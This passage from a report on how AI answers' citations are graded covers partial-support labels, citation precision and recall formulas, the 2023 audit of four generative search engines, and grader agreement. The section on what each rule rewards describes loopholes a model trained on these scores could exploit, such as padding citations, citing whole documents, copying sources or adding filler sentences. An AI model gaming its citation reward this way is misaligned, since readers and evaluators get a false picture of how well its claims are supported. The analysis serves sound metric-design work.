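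A sentence with one unsupported claim out of six gets the same grade as a sentence with five unsupported claims out of six. But the data also includes the grade for each claim, so anyone can see which ones were unsupported. Splitting a sentence can lose meaning that depends on how its claims fit together. For example, one sentence says that Elisabeth Murdoch set up a production company after she quit as a broadcaster. The language model that split it produced one claim about the company and another about her quitting, and lost the word "after". A source could support both claims even if it put the events in the opposite order. Kamoi and colleagues corrected such errors by hand in their test data.

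### Separate labels for separate questions

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited 484 people with training and work experience across 32 fields. The experts wrote questions from their own work, then judged AI systems' answers sentence by sentence. They labeled support as complete, partial or incomplete, with "missing" for a sentence without a citation and "N/A" for a dead link. If a sentence had several citations, the experts judged them together, so a partial label describes the combined evidence rather than any single page.

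For each partial label, experts had to quote the unsupported phrase and explain why the support was incomplete. They judged separately whether the sentence was correct, how relevant it was to the question, whether it needed a citation and how reliable the source was. A claim with complete support can therefore be correct but irrelevant, or wrong because the source is unreliable.

The instructions are more relaxed than Liu and colleagues'. Experts could assume some common-sense facts that the source left out, and they only had to skim long documents and search them for keywords. A keyword search can easily miss support that is worded differently. Experts still took an average of 13.8 minutes on an answer of about six sentences, including the time spent rewriting it to correct its faults. Liu and colleagues' graders needed about four minutes for a response with citations.

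Several schemes from 2025 and 2026 add contradiction or uncertainty. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* uses a scale from −1 to 1, which splits the middle grade into one range for missing parts and another for contradicted parts. A score between 0 and 1 means some evidence is missing but no part of the claim is likely to be false. A score between −1 and 0 means the claim as a whole must be false, although parts are probably true. The instructions do not define the difference between 0.4 and 0.6.

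*SemanticCite* (2025), a tool for checking academic citations, adds an "uncertain" class for cases that cannot be clearly decided. This keeps a grader's doubt separate from the source's incomplete support. Without it, an unsure grader may choose partial support as a compromise. The legal proposal adds a class for contradiction, which includes cases where the source supplies a rule that makes the claim false in context, even if the source does not address the claim directly.

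The table shows how some of these schemes treat four kinds of source.

| Scheme | Backs one part, omits the rest | Backs one part, contradicts the rest | Contradicts everything | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, paper | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Liu and colleagues, guidelines | Partial | Unclear | None | None |
| Thakur and colleagues, definitions | Partial | Partial | No exact fit | None |
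| Yue and colleagues | Extrapolatory | Contradictory | Contradictory | Extrapolatory |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* | Between 0 and 1 | Between −1 and 0 | −1 | 0 |

### What a single middle grade hides

A partial grade does not identify which part of a statement the source fails to support. In the Macquarie Island example, the reader has to look up the location elsewhere, while in the German unemployment example, the number the user asked for is wrong. The evidence that Liu and colleagues' graders copied out helps a little. It shows only what the source supports, but someone can compare it with the statement to work out what is missing. The published scores do not include this evidence.

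The grade also doesn't show whether the unsupported part matters. If a source confirms that the New York subway opened in 1904 but not that it opened late in the year, the missing detail matters to few readers. But if a source recommends aspirin in pregnancy without confirming the week in which to start, the missing detail could affect someone's treatment. Counting unsupported words would not separate these cases, since each has only a few. In Kamoi and colleagues' data, an average of about a quarter of the words in a partially supported claim lacked support, but this figure doesn't measure how important those words were.

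*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) records both kinds of information. Its annotators labeled each claim's importance separately from whether the evidence supported or refuted it, and marked the erroneous words in refuted claims. Two more annotators relabeled a sample of 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on importance for 96% of them. The labels apply to whole claims, so in a sentence like the one about aspirin, the starting week would have to be a separate claim to get its own label.

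More detailed labels can be harder to agree on. In the test of *GANDR*, the tool and two law-trained annotators often agreed that a claim lacked full support but disagreed on whether to call it partial, unsupported or miscited. Researchers also tend to merge detailed labels when they calculate results. For example, *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of clinical answers, combines "not supported" and "contradicted" into one class when it measures agreement.

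For most audits, a better compromise would be to keep the three grades and have graders mark which words the source doesn't support and whether it omits or contradicts them. Graders already have to find those words to rule out full support, so this should add little work. The importance of those words is harder to record because it depends on what the user needs. Someone writing a history of the subway, for example, might care a great deal about "late 1904".

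## Turning grades into citation precision and recall

Once graders have marked every citation, researchers reduce the marks to a few percentages so that they can compare systems. Liu and colleagues use citation recall, the percentage of statements that are supported by their citations, and citation precision, the percentage of citations that support their statements. An engine that rarely cites can have high precision, but its recall will be low. Attaching every page on the internet to every statement would produce high recall but very low precision.

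### The basic formulas

Liu and colleagues define the two scores and their combination as follows:

- Citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need a citation
- Citation precision = (*Tfs* + *Tps*) / *N*
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall depends on the joint judgment, so a statement that its citations only partly support scores the same as one with no support. In the formula for precision, *N* is the number of citations in the answer, *Tfs* is the number that fully support their statement on their own, and *Tps* is the number of partial citations that earn credit. A partial citation earns credit only if no single citation fully supports the statement but all of the statement's citations together do.

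In the cycling example, the pages on cardiovascular health and cholesterol each partially support the sentence and together support all of it, so both count. Recall is 1/1 and precision is 2/2. If both pages had covered the same benefit, recall and precision would be zero.

Now suppose that the engine adds a third page, which confirms both benefits. Recall stays at 100%, but precision falls from 100% to 33%, even though the new page is the best source of the three. The two partial pages no longer count as supporting citations, because the new page supports the sentence on its own. A careful reader might still welcome them as confirmation.

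F1 is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall. Liu and colleagues give an example with three fully supported statements and eight citations, only three of which receive credit, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%. The ordinary average would be about 69%, but F1 is 55%.

### Half credit at TREC

At TREC, Thakur and colleagues scored full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Weighted precision is the sum of these scores divided by the number of judged citations, and weighted recall is the same sum divided by the number of sentences.

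Their example is a three-sentence answer. One passage partially supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. The support scores are 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the same answer would get a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3, because the partial citation would score 0.

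Participants could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence, but TREC lacked the resources to have them all read, so judges graded only the first. Sources that each support a different part of a sentence therefore never get joint credit. The sentence about cycling would score 0.5 on both measures, because judges would not read the page on cholesterol.

Useless passages cited after the first don't lower a system's score, although Thakur and colleagues describe precision as a penalty for citing too much. With one judged citation per cited sentence, weighted recall equals weighted precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have a citation. In the example, this gives 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. If every sentence has a citation, the two scores are identical.

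### One answer under several rules

To compare the rules, suppose that an engine writes this answer about cycling. All five statements need a citation.

| Statement | Grades of its citations | Joint judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol | Partial, partial | Yes |
| It puts less strain on the knees than running | Full | Yes |
| Cyclists sleep better and take fewer sick days | Partial | No |
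| Cycling to work costs less than driving | Full, none | Yes |
| Helmets reduce head injuries | No citation | No |

Liu and colleagues' rule gives a recall of 3/5. Four of the six citations earn credit: the two that give full support and the two that partially support the first statement.

A simpler method ignores the joint judgment and gives every partial grade the same value, either zero, a half or one. Precision is then the average value of the six citations. For recall, each statement can take the value of its best citation. The last row of the table uses TREC's method, which gives partial support half credit and counts only the first citation of each statement.

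| Rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 60% | 67% | 63% |
| Partial counts as half | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| Partial counts as zero | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| Partial counts as full | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| Thakur and colleagues | 60% | 75% | 67% |

F1 ranges from 36% to 82% for the same answer and the same grades, depending on the scoring rule. Two rules can also produce the same total for different reasons. Half credit gives half a point each to the statements about cholesterol and sick days, while Liu and colleagues' rule gives a whole point to the first and nothing to the second. Both totals come to 60%, but only Liu and colleagues' rule reflects that a reader can completely confirm one statement and not the other.

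TREC's scores also depend on the order of the citations. If the engine had listed the useless page about the cost of driving first, weighted precision would fall from 75% to 50% and weighted recall from 60% to 40%.

*InsightRAG* (2026), which describes a system for writing scientific surveys, takes the most lenient approach and gives partial support full credit. It used a model to grade 74 pairs of claims and sources with three labels, then combined full and partial support into a single "supported" rate. Its definition of partial support includes claims that overstate the source, so an overstatement counts as a success.

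Another option is to leave partial cases out of the calculation. *EarlyDx* (2026) tried this with diagnoses that models proposed for emergency patients, where the patient's record might support a diagnosis only in part. The scores barely differed from those that counted partial cases as errors, and the systems ranked the same. For the cycling answer, this option would leave two citations with full support and one with none, a precision of 67%.

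### When the ranking reverses

The choice of rule matters more when systems differ in how often they get partial grades. Suppose two systems each write ten statements with one citation apiece. System A gets six grades of full support and four of no support. System B gets four of full support, five of partial support and one of no support. With one citation per statement, each system's recall equals its precision.

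| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial counts as zero | 60% | 40% |
| Partial counts as half | 60% | 65% |
| Partial counts as full | 60% | 90% |

Liu and colleagues' rule gives the same result as the first row, because no statement has a second page to complete the evidence. The systems tie when a partial grade is worth 0.4, since 4 + 5 × 0.4 = 6. System A is better for someone who wants statements they can fully confirm, and System B is better for someone who mainly wants to avoid citations that give no support.

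Now suppose that System B adds a second page to each of its five partly supported statements. Each new page also gives only partial support alone, but each pair gives full support. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, precision rises from 40% to 93% (14 of 15 citations), and recall rises to 90%. Precision falls from 65% to 60% under the half-credit rule, and from 40% to 27% if partial support counts as zero. It falls in both cases, even though the system added the missing evidence, because neither rule judges the two pages together.

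Rankings also reverse in real results. In the study of clinical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported a strict rate, which counts only full support, and a lenient rate, which also counts partial support. Both rates cover only claims with at least one accurate quote. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the strict rate (44.1% vs. 37.8%) but lower on the lenient rate (83.1% vs. 99.7%).

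The scores also depend on the denominator. Claude Haiku 4.5 attached an accurate quote to only 56.5% of its claims. Across all claims, 24.9% of Haiku's had full support, compared with 37.1% for Claude Opus 5, so the larger model led even under the strict definition. The lenient rate also obscured most of the differences between systems. Eleven of the fourteen models scored between 98.2% and 100% on it, while their strict rates ranged from 33.8% to 79.0%.

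*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways of answering 13 questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had compiled from them. An automatic judge graded each cited claim. The retrieval system's citations fully supported 53.8% of its claims and partially supported 31.1%, compared with 41.5% and 51.0% for the wiki system.

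The retrieval system leads if partial grades count as zero, and leads narrowly, 69.4% to 67.0%, if they count as half. If they count as full, the wiki leads 92.5% to 84.9%. The order changes when a partial grade counts as about 0.62. It is uncertain which system cites better, because the judge agreed with human annotators less than Cochran had required in advance.

Publishing the shares of all three grades, as both of these studies do, lets readers run this kind of check with their own value for partial support. If statements have several citations, readers also need the joint judgments.

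### ALCE and LongBench-Cite

Two widely known benchmarks automate the scoring. Both treat partial support in a more complicated way than counting it as none.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). Models answer questions from three datasets and cite 100-word passages, with at most three citations per statement. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counted nine studies that had reused ALCE.

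ALCE uses an entailment model that outputs only yes or no. For recall, the software joins all the passages that a statement cites and uses the model to check whether the combined text supports the statement. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, so a partly supported statement scores 0.

To measure precision, the software checks whether each citation is "irrelevant", meaning that it does not support the statement by itself and the other citations support the statement without it. A citation earns credit if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Both pages on the benefits of cycling earn credit because they support the statement only together. On the five-statement answer, ALCE's rule gives the same scores as Liu and colleagues' rule, 60% and 67%.

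The two rules give different results when partial sources overlap. Suppose the sentence on cycling cites one page on cardiovascular health and two on cholesterol. Liu and colleagues' rule credits all three pages. ALCE's rule treats each page on cholesterol as irrelevant because the other one still covers cholesterol, so neither earns credit and precision is 1/3. Yet the sentence would lose its full support if both were removed.

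Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalizes some partial citations. They used it because no model at the time could reliably recognize partial support, including ChatGPT, which did poorly when they tried it. When ALCE marked a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time.

For human grading, Gao and colleagues used the three grades and a more lenient rule. If a statement's citations together fully support it, every citation that gives at least partial support counts toward precision. If the sentence on cycling cites two pages that each partly support it and a third that confirms both benefits, its precision is 100% under this rule. Liu and colleagues' rule and the automatic version of ALCE both give 33%.

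By 2024, researchers were asking language models to identify partial support. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for answers about long documents that uses GPT-4o to grade citations. Partial support earns half credit in recall, which is graded on all of a statement's cited snippets together, but full credit in precision, which is graded on each snippet separately. Wang and colleagues reused this grading in their study of citation length.

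In the cycling answer, the sentence about sleep and sick days now gets half a point, so recall is 3.5/5, or 70%. Five of the six citations are at least partly useful, so precision is 83% and F1 is 76%.

That F1 combines the totals for the whole answer. Wang and colleagues instead calculated F1 for each statement and averaged the results. The five statements would score 1, 1, 0.67, 0.67 and 0, for an average of 67%. Two papers can therefore report F1 scores nine points apart for the same grades.

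### What each rule rewards

Developers now use such scores to train models as well as to test them, so a weakness in a formula can affect how a model learns to cite. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a model to research questions and write long answers. The training reward includes citation recall, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.

Recall alone rewards citing many pages, because extra sources can only help the joint judgment. Precision is supposed to prevent this, but in *DR Tulu* the judge checks only whether the combined text of a claim's sources is relevant, so a model could add three useless pages to a good one without lowering its score much. *Dr.Credit* (2026), on training a similar system, penalizes this by taking the harmonic mean of joint support and the share of sources that individually support the claim. With one fully supporting source and three useless ones, the score would be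 0.4 instead of 1.

LongBench-Cite has a related loophole, because a model could cite the whole document for every statement. Zhang, Bai and colleagues therefore report the average length of the cited snippets beside F1. The average for GPT-4o in 2024 was 220 tokens, or about six sentences.

Strict rules can reward citing too little. In the cycling answer, the page about sleep doesn't raise recall under Liu and colleagues' rule, and it lowers precision. If the engine deleted that citation, its precision would rise from 67% to 80% and its recall would stay at 60%, but the reader would lose the only evidence for half of the statement. With half credit, the deletion would lower recall from 60% to 50%, which would discourage it.

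Copying does well under every rule, because a source nearly always supports its own words. Gao and colleagues tested this by submitting the top retrieved passage as the answer, with a citation to itself. It scored 99.4% on both recall and precision, though its fluency score was only 20.8, compared with 66.6 for ChatGPT. When they submitted only the first two sentences of the passage, fluency was as good as ChatGPT's and both citation scores were 98.7%. Only correctness, the share of expected short answers that the text contained, was much lower, at 18.9% compared with ChatGPT's 40.4%.

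Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four commercial engines. Engines whose statements more closely resembled their sources had higher precision, with a correlation of 0.80. A sample of four is weak evidence by itself, but the correlation is consistent with the copying test.

Whether shorter sentences raise recall also depends on the rule for partial support. Suppose a sentence makes two claims and the cited source supports only one. If only full support counts, splitting the sentence in two and repeating the citation raises recall from 0 to 1/2. If partial support counts as full, the same split lowers recall from 1 to 1/2, so a system scores higher by putting unsupported claims in the same sentence as supported ones.

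In this case, half credit gives the same score as splitting the sentence into claims, but only because exactly half of the claims have support. A sentence with one or two supported claims out of three also gets 0.5, but would get 1/3 or 2/3 if split.

Filler sentences can also raise a score. LongBench-Cite gives a recall of 1 to uncited sentences that only introduce, connect or summarize. Two such sentences would raise the cycling answer's recall from 70% to 79% without adding any evidence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which adapts the reward from *DR Tulu*, also gives uncited claims a precision of 1, so a linking sentence gets a perfect F1.

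TREC's 2024 formula has the opposite effect, because it counts every sentence and gives no credit to those without a citation. A system can respond by dropping its summary or by attaching a citation to it. The 2025 competition limited answers to 400 words (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). This also limits how much a system can gain by adding sentences that are easy to support.

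## The 2023 audit of four generative search engines

Liu and colleagues developed their grading method to audit four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Between late February and late March 2023, they put 1,450 queries to each engine and saved its first complete answer. They left out OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations at the time.

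### Queries and graders

The queries came from 12 sources, so that the results would not depend on one kind of question. Seven sources were subsets of NaturalQuestions, a collection of past Google searches matched with answers from Wikipedia. The subsets differ in whether the answer is in a paragraph, a list or a table, and in whether a short phrase such as a name can answer the question. One subset has no Wikipedia answer at all. Each subset supplied 100 queries, and five other sources supplied 150 each:

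- essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford, such as "Should wealth be inheritable?"
- debate topics written by a language model
- old posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations
- new posts from the same forum
- keyword searches based on the titles of wikiHow articles

The researchers submitted each Reddit question as soon as someone posted it, before search engines could index the discussion, which made it harder for an engine to find a ready-made answer. Engines mostly answered the wikiHow titles with text copied from wikiHow, so the researchers had a language model reduce titles such as "How to Cut An Avocado" to keywords such as "cut avocado".

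The graders were 34 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, they read the guidelines, graded five answers and received personal feedback. For each answer, a worker first saw the text without its citations and rated its fluency and how helpful and informative it seemed, each on a five-point scale. The worker then removed the statements that needed no citation and judged how well the citations supported the rest. Grading an answer with citations took about four minutes and paid $1.00.

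For most answers, only one worker graded each answer. Three workers graded each answer in a sample of 250, and any two of them agreed on at least 82% of each kind of judgment.

NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries, so its scores cover only about 1,120 queries. The other engines answered more than 99.5%. NeevaAI showed its answers on an ordinary search results page, so users still had search results to read when it gave no answer. Liu and colleagues report that engines didn't gain from abstaining in practice, although skipping difficult questions could in principle raise an engine's scores.

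### Recall and precision

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | Fluency (of 5) | Perceived usefulness (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
| Mean | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

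YouChat's main fault was that it often gave no citation. The citations it did give earned credit almost two thirds of the time, but only one in nine of its statements had full support. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations, yet about 41% of its statements lacked full support. Bing Chat, NeevaAI and perplexity.ai have F1 scores within about one point of each other, so F1 doesn't show this difference between citation accuracy and full support.

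The means count each engine equally, so YouChat has a large effect on them. Without it, mean recall rises from 51.5% to 65.0% and mean precision from 74.5% to 78.1%. "About half of statements" therefore describes none of the four engines well, since three did better and one did far worse. It also doesn't describe what a typical user saw, which depends on how many people used each engine. Microsoft reported 45 million chats in the first month of Bing Chat's public preview, so an average weighted by use might give that engine much more influence.

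About half of the statements failed on recall, but that half includes statements with partial support. News coverage made the result sound worse than it was. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, reported that about half of the statements had "no supportive citations".

The precision result is also easy to misread, partly because Liu and colleagues describe it in two ways. They write in the abstract that 74.5% of citations "support" their sentences, but in the results section that these citations "fully support" them. The first wording is correct, because the figure also includes some citations that give only partial support, though Liu and colleagues do not report how many.

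The 25.5% of citations that earned no credit also did so for different reasons. According to the notes that Liu and colleagues published with their data, they counted a citation as no support if the worker could not open the page, found the statement too unclear to judge, or found that the page both supported and refuted it. Other citations gave partial support that earned no credit. The figure therefore does not mean that a quarter of the citations led to irrelevant pages. In a set of 11,037 support judgments that Liu and colleagues released for research on automatic judges, 73% were full support, 17% partial and 10% none.

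### Which questions were hardest

The engines cited best when the web had a ready-made answer. These are the averages for the four engines on each source of queries:

| Source of queries | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essay questions | 44.3% | 67.8% | 4.38 |
| Debate topics | 47.9% | 70.3% | 4.43 |
| Explain Like I'm Five, new posts | 46.0% | 71.3% | 4.39 |
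| Explain Like I'm Five, old posts | 48.5% | 73.2% | 4.45 |
| wikiHow keywords | 52.5% | 78.7% | 4.48 |
| Google searches, no Wikipedia answer | 53.4% | 73.5% | 4.52 |
| Google searches, table, no short answer | 47.1% | 71.1% | 4.49 |
| Google searches, list, no short answer | 53.9% | 74.5% | 4.58 |
| Google searches, paragraph, no short answer | 59.7% | 78.7% | 4.60 |
| Google searches, table, short answer | 60.8% | 74.2% | 4.55 |
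| Google searches, list, short answer | 63.5% | 76.4% | 4.68 |
| Google searches, paragraph, short answer | 65.9% | 81.5% | 4.62 |

Recall varied more than precision. It was lowest for the essay questions and almost 22 points higher for searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. Without YouChat, recall still rose from 58.0% for the essay questions to 77.3% for those searches.

Liu and colleagues suggest that recall depends on how relevant the retrieved pages are. If no page answers the question, the engine makes statements that its citations don't support. The researchers did not test this directly, for example by giving an engine better pages for the same question, but the explanation fits the low scores for essay questions, whose answers an engine can rarely copy from one page.

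The engines also had trouble with questions about tables. One user asked how many Grammys Beyoncé had won without Destiny's Child, her former group. No single cell of a Wikipedia table gives that number. The retrieved pages might give her total number of awards or describe the group's first one, and engines often combined such facts into a clumsy answer. Responses to queries that needed a table and had no short answer got the lowest fluency rating of the 12 query sources, 4.36, compared with 4.48 overall.

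### Did more useful answers have worse citations?

Liu and colleagues report that engines whose answers seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Bing Chat had the highest precision and the lowest usefulness rating, and YouChat had the reverse.

The four pairs of averages in the first table are enough to reproduce this figure, so it rests on four data points, however many answers went into each average. Strong correlations are common with so few points. Four random pairs of unrelated, normally distributed measures would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 4.5% of the time. The differences in usefulness are also small, with only 0.28 points on a five-point scale separating YouChat from Bing Chat.

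The differences between these engines seem to be real. Bing Chat had the highest precision on all 12 query sources and the lowest usefulness rating on nine of them. But a comparison of four engines cannot establish the reason, because they also differed in their language models, their search systems and how they displayed answers, and any of these could have affected both scores.

The relationship reverses when comparing types of question instead of engines. Across the 12 rows of the second table, precision and usefulness correlate at about +0.74. Questions with a ready-made answer tend to get answers that are both more useful and better cited. An answer may look helpful just because the question was easy, so looking helpful is not in itself a sign of bad citations.

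Recall does not show a clear trade-off with usefulness either. Liu and colleagues conclude that the more helpful responses often have more unsupported statements or inaccurate citations. YouChat fits this description, with the highest usefulness and by far the lowest recall. But among the other three engines, usefulness and recall rise together, from Bing Chat to NeevaAI to perplexity.ai.

Nelson Liu told Stanford HAI that people should be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing. The published correlation doesn't test this, because workers rated the usefulness of whole answers and the correlation compares each engine's averages. An engine's most convincing statements could be its best supported, even if its overall precision is low. The released data include a usefulness rating and support judgments for each answer, so researchers could at least check whether the correlation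 holds among a single engine's answers.

### The copying explanation

Liu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to copying. Copying keeps citations accurate, but the copied text may not answer the question. An engine that departs from its sources can write something more relevant, but there is a greater risk that the sources don't support it.

In one example, Bing Chat answered an All Souls question about whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. The search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied statements from them and cited them accurately, but its answer was about biological evolution rather than the evolution of society.

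To measure how much the search engines copied from their sources, the researchers compared each statement with the evidence that workers had taken from the cited page. They used BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the texts. Bing Chat had the highest BLEU score (44.1), followed by NeevaAI (30.0), YouChat (28.6) and perplexity.ai (22.3). Both measures of similarity had a correlation of 0.80 with citation precision.

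With only four engines, two unrelated measures would correlate at least this strongly about 20% of the time. The correlation between BLEU and precision depends almost entirely on Bing Chat, and without that engine it is about −0.4. Perplexity.ai copied the least of the four, yet its precision was slightly higher than NeevaAI's and nine points higher than YouChat's.

Workers copied out evidence only when a citation gave full or partial support, so the similarity scores leave out every citation that gave no support. Supported statements often resembled their sources, but the scores can't be used to check whether unsupported statements resembled theirs less.

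Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, provide a better test, because they varied the amount of rewriting and kept the evidence the same. They collected 480 questions, including Google searches and requests for medical advice, and prepared five kinds of answer to them:

- a list of source excerpts
- direct quotes joined into a single answer
- a paraphrase of those quotes
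- a concise version that could drop details and draw conclusions from the quotes
- a version to which the model had added information

GPT-4 wrote all of these except the list of excerpts. Thirty-one Mechanical Turk workers then rated the answers and checked their citations. As the answers moved further from the wording of the sources, perceived usefulness rose and the share of fully supported sentences tended to fall. Liu and colleagues had proposed the same trade-off, but for citation precision instead of recall. Part of the fall was inevitable because the instructions for the last version asked for information that was not in the quotes.

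The trade-off need not be severe. The concise version was clearly more useful than the paraphrase, and its citations still fully supported more than 75% of its sentences. One question was whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted and paraphrased answers listed facts about each director and left the reader to compare them. The concise answer was no, and it gave the two directors' nationalities, which the cited quotes supported.

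Citation precision was between 95% and 100% across the five kinds of answer. These figures are not comparable with the 74.5% in the 2023 audit, because Worledge and colleagues counted a citation as precise if it supported at least one claim in the sentence, giving full credit for partial support.

The comparison within their study is more informative. They also tested Google Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 wrote an answer without sources and other software then found citations for it. Under the same lenient definition, both had much lower precision than the five main kinds of answer, which started from quotes the system had already selected. Gemini also added some of its citations after writing the text. Choosing the evidence before writing may therefore protect precision, even when the wording changes a lot.

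Copying also makes answers faster to check, which neither recall nor precision measures. Workers needed over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than one made of quotes, and up to three times as long for some of the more freely worded answers. Someone can check a direct quote by finding the same words on the page, but has to interpret a reworded claim before checking it.

### Truth and the reader's own checks

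Liu and colleagues did not ask their workers whether the answers were true. YouChat's recall of 11.1% means readers could rarely confirm its statements from its citations, but most of those statements may still have been correct. In another 2023 study, which Liu and colleagues discuss, Denis Peskoff and Brandon Stewart examined accuracy by having experts judge answers from ChatGPT and YouChat to 100 expert-written questions. The experts found the answers coherent and concise, but short of sources and often inaccurate.

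The usefulness ratings don't measure accuracy. The workers hadn't asked the questions themselves, and they rated each answer before opening its sources, so they could easily have given a confidently worded mistake a high rating.

The audit is also weak evidence of how ordinary readers use citations, because its workers were paid to open the cited pages. Liu told Stanford HAI that when he reads Wikipedia, "I almost never check the sources it cites." He trusted Wikipedia because of its reputation, and generative search engines had not yet earned a similar one.

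Later evidence suggests that most readers of AI answers don't check either. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to a results page with a Google AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in the overview. The researchers probably missed some clicks, because they collected at most three sources per overview and did so in April, by which time some overviews may have changed, but even several times as many clicks would be a small share.

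Even when asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, the 12 students in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is too small to give reliable rates for the public.

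Readers may nevertheless take the presence of citations as a sign of quality. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search. Voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to label each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They estimated how strongly the number of each kind predicted the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones.

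These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. But they suggest a limit to the trade-off in the 2023 audit, where workers rated usefulness with the citations hidden. YouChat got the highest rating, but workers might have preferred another engine if they had seen how few citations YouChat gave.

### What became of the four engines

NeevaAI closed within months of the audit. Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine* gave the closing date as 2 June 2023 and reported that the company had not attracted enough users. The founders blamed default search settings and people's loyalty to their existing search engines, according to BigDATAwire (2023). Snowflake, a data company, bought Neeva to use its technology for searching business data.

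Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Microsoft Copilot on 15 November 2023 (Microsoft, 2023). By the time Liu and colleagues published the final version of their paper that December, one of the other three products had closed. In November 2024, Worledge and colleagues listed YouChat among the engines that gave answers with citations. Perplexity was still an independent company in June 2026, when The Straits Times (2026) reported that it planned to sell shares to the public.

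## How far human graders agree with one another

Most of the answers in the 2023 audit were each graded by only one worker, so the reliability of its scores depends partly on whether another worker would have chosen the same grades. Researchers test this by having two or more people grade the same citations independently.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of citations that two graders mark the same way. It can be high even when the graders don't read the sources. If two graders each choose full support at random nine times out of ten, and no support otherwise, they will agree on about 82% of citations (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

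Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

*Po* is the raw agreement and *Pe* is the agreement expected by chance. *Pe* is the sum, over all grades, of the share of items one grader gave that grade multiplied by the share the other grader gave it. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

In their study of clinical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published the counts for two people who compared 70 claims with the quotes attached to them. "Neither" means the quotes gave no support or contradicted the claim.

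| | Second grader: full | Second grader: partial | Second grader: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: full | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| First grader: partial | 2 | 25 | 1 |
| First grader: neither | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The graders agreed on 33 + 25 + 6 = 64 of the 70 claims, or 91.4%. The first chose full support 34 times and the second 36 times, so by chance they would both choose it for 34/70 × 36/70 = 25.0% of claims. The same calculation gives 15.4% for partial support and 1.1% for no support. The total agreement expected by chance, *Pe*, is therefore 41.6%, and kappa is 0.85.

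Agreement can also differ from grade to grade. One measure of agreement on a grade is twice the number of claims on which both graders chose it, divided by the total number of times the two graders chose it. By this measure, agreement was 94% for full support, 91% for partial support and 80% for no support. The figure for partial support is high even though five of the six disagreements involved it.

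The researchers had chosen the 70 claims so that an automatic judge's grades were 30 full, 30 partial and 10 neither. When one grade dominates, the same raw agreement can give a much lower kappa. Here are two invented pairs of graders who each mark 100 citations, with their disagreements split evenly in both directions:

| | Even mix of grades | Mostly full support |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose full support | 45 | 88 |
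| Both choose less than full support | 45 | 2 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Agreement on "full" | 90% | 95% |
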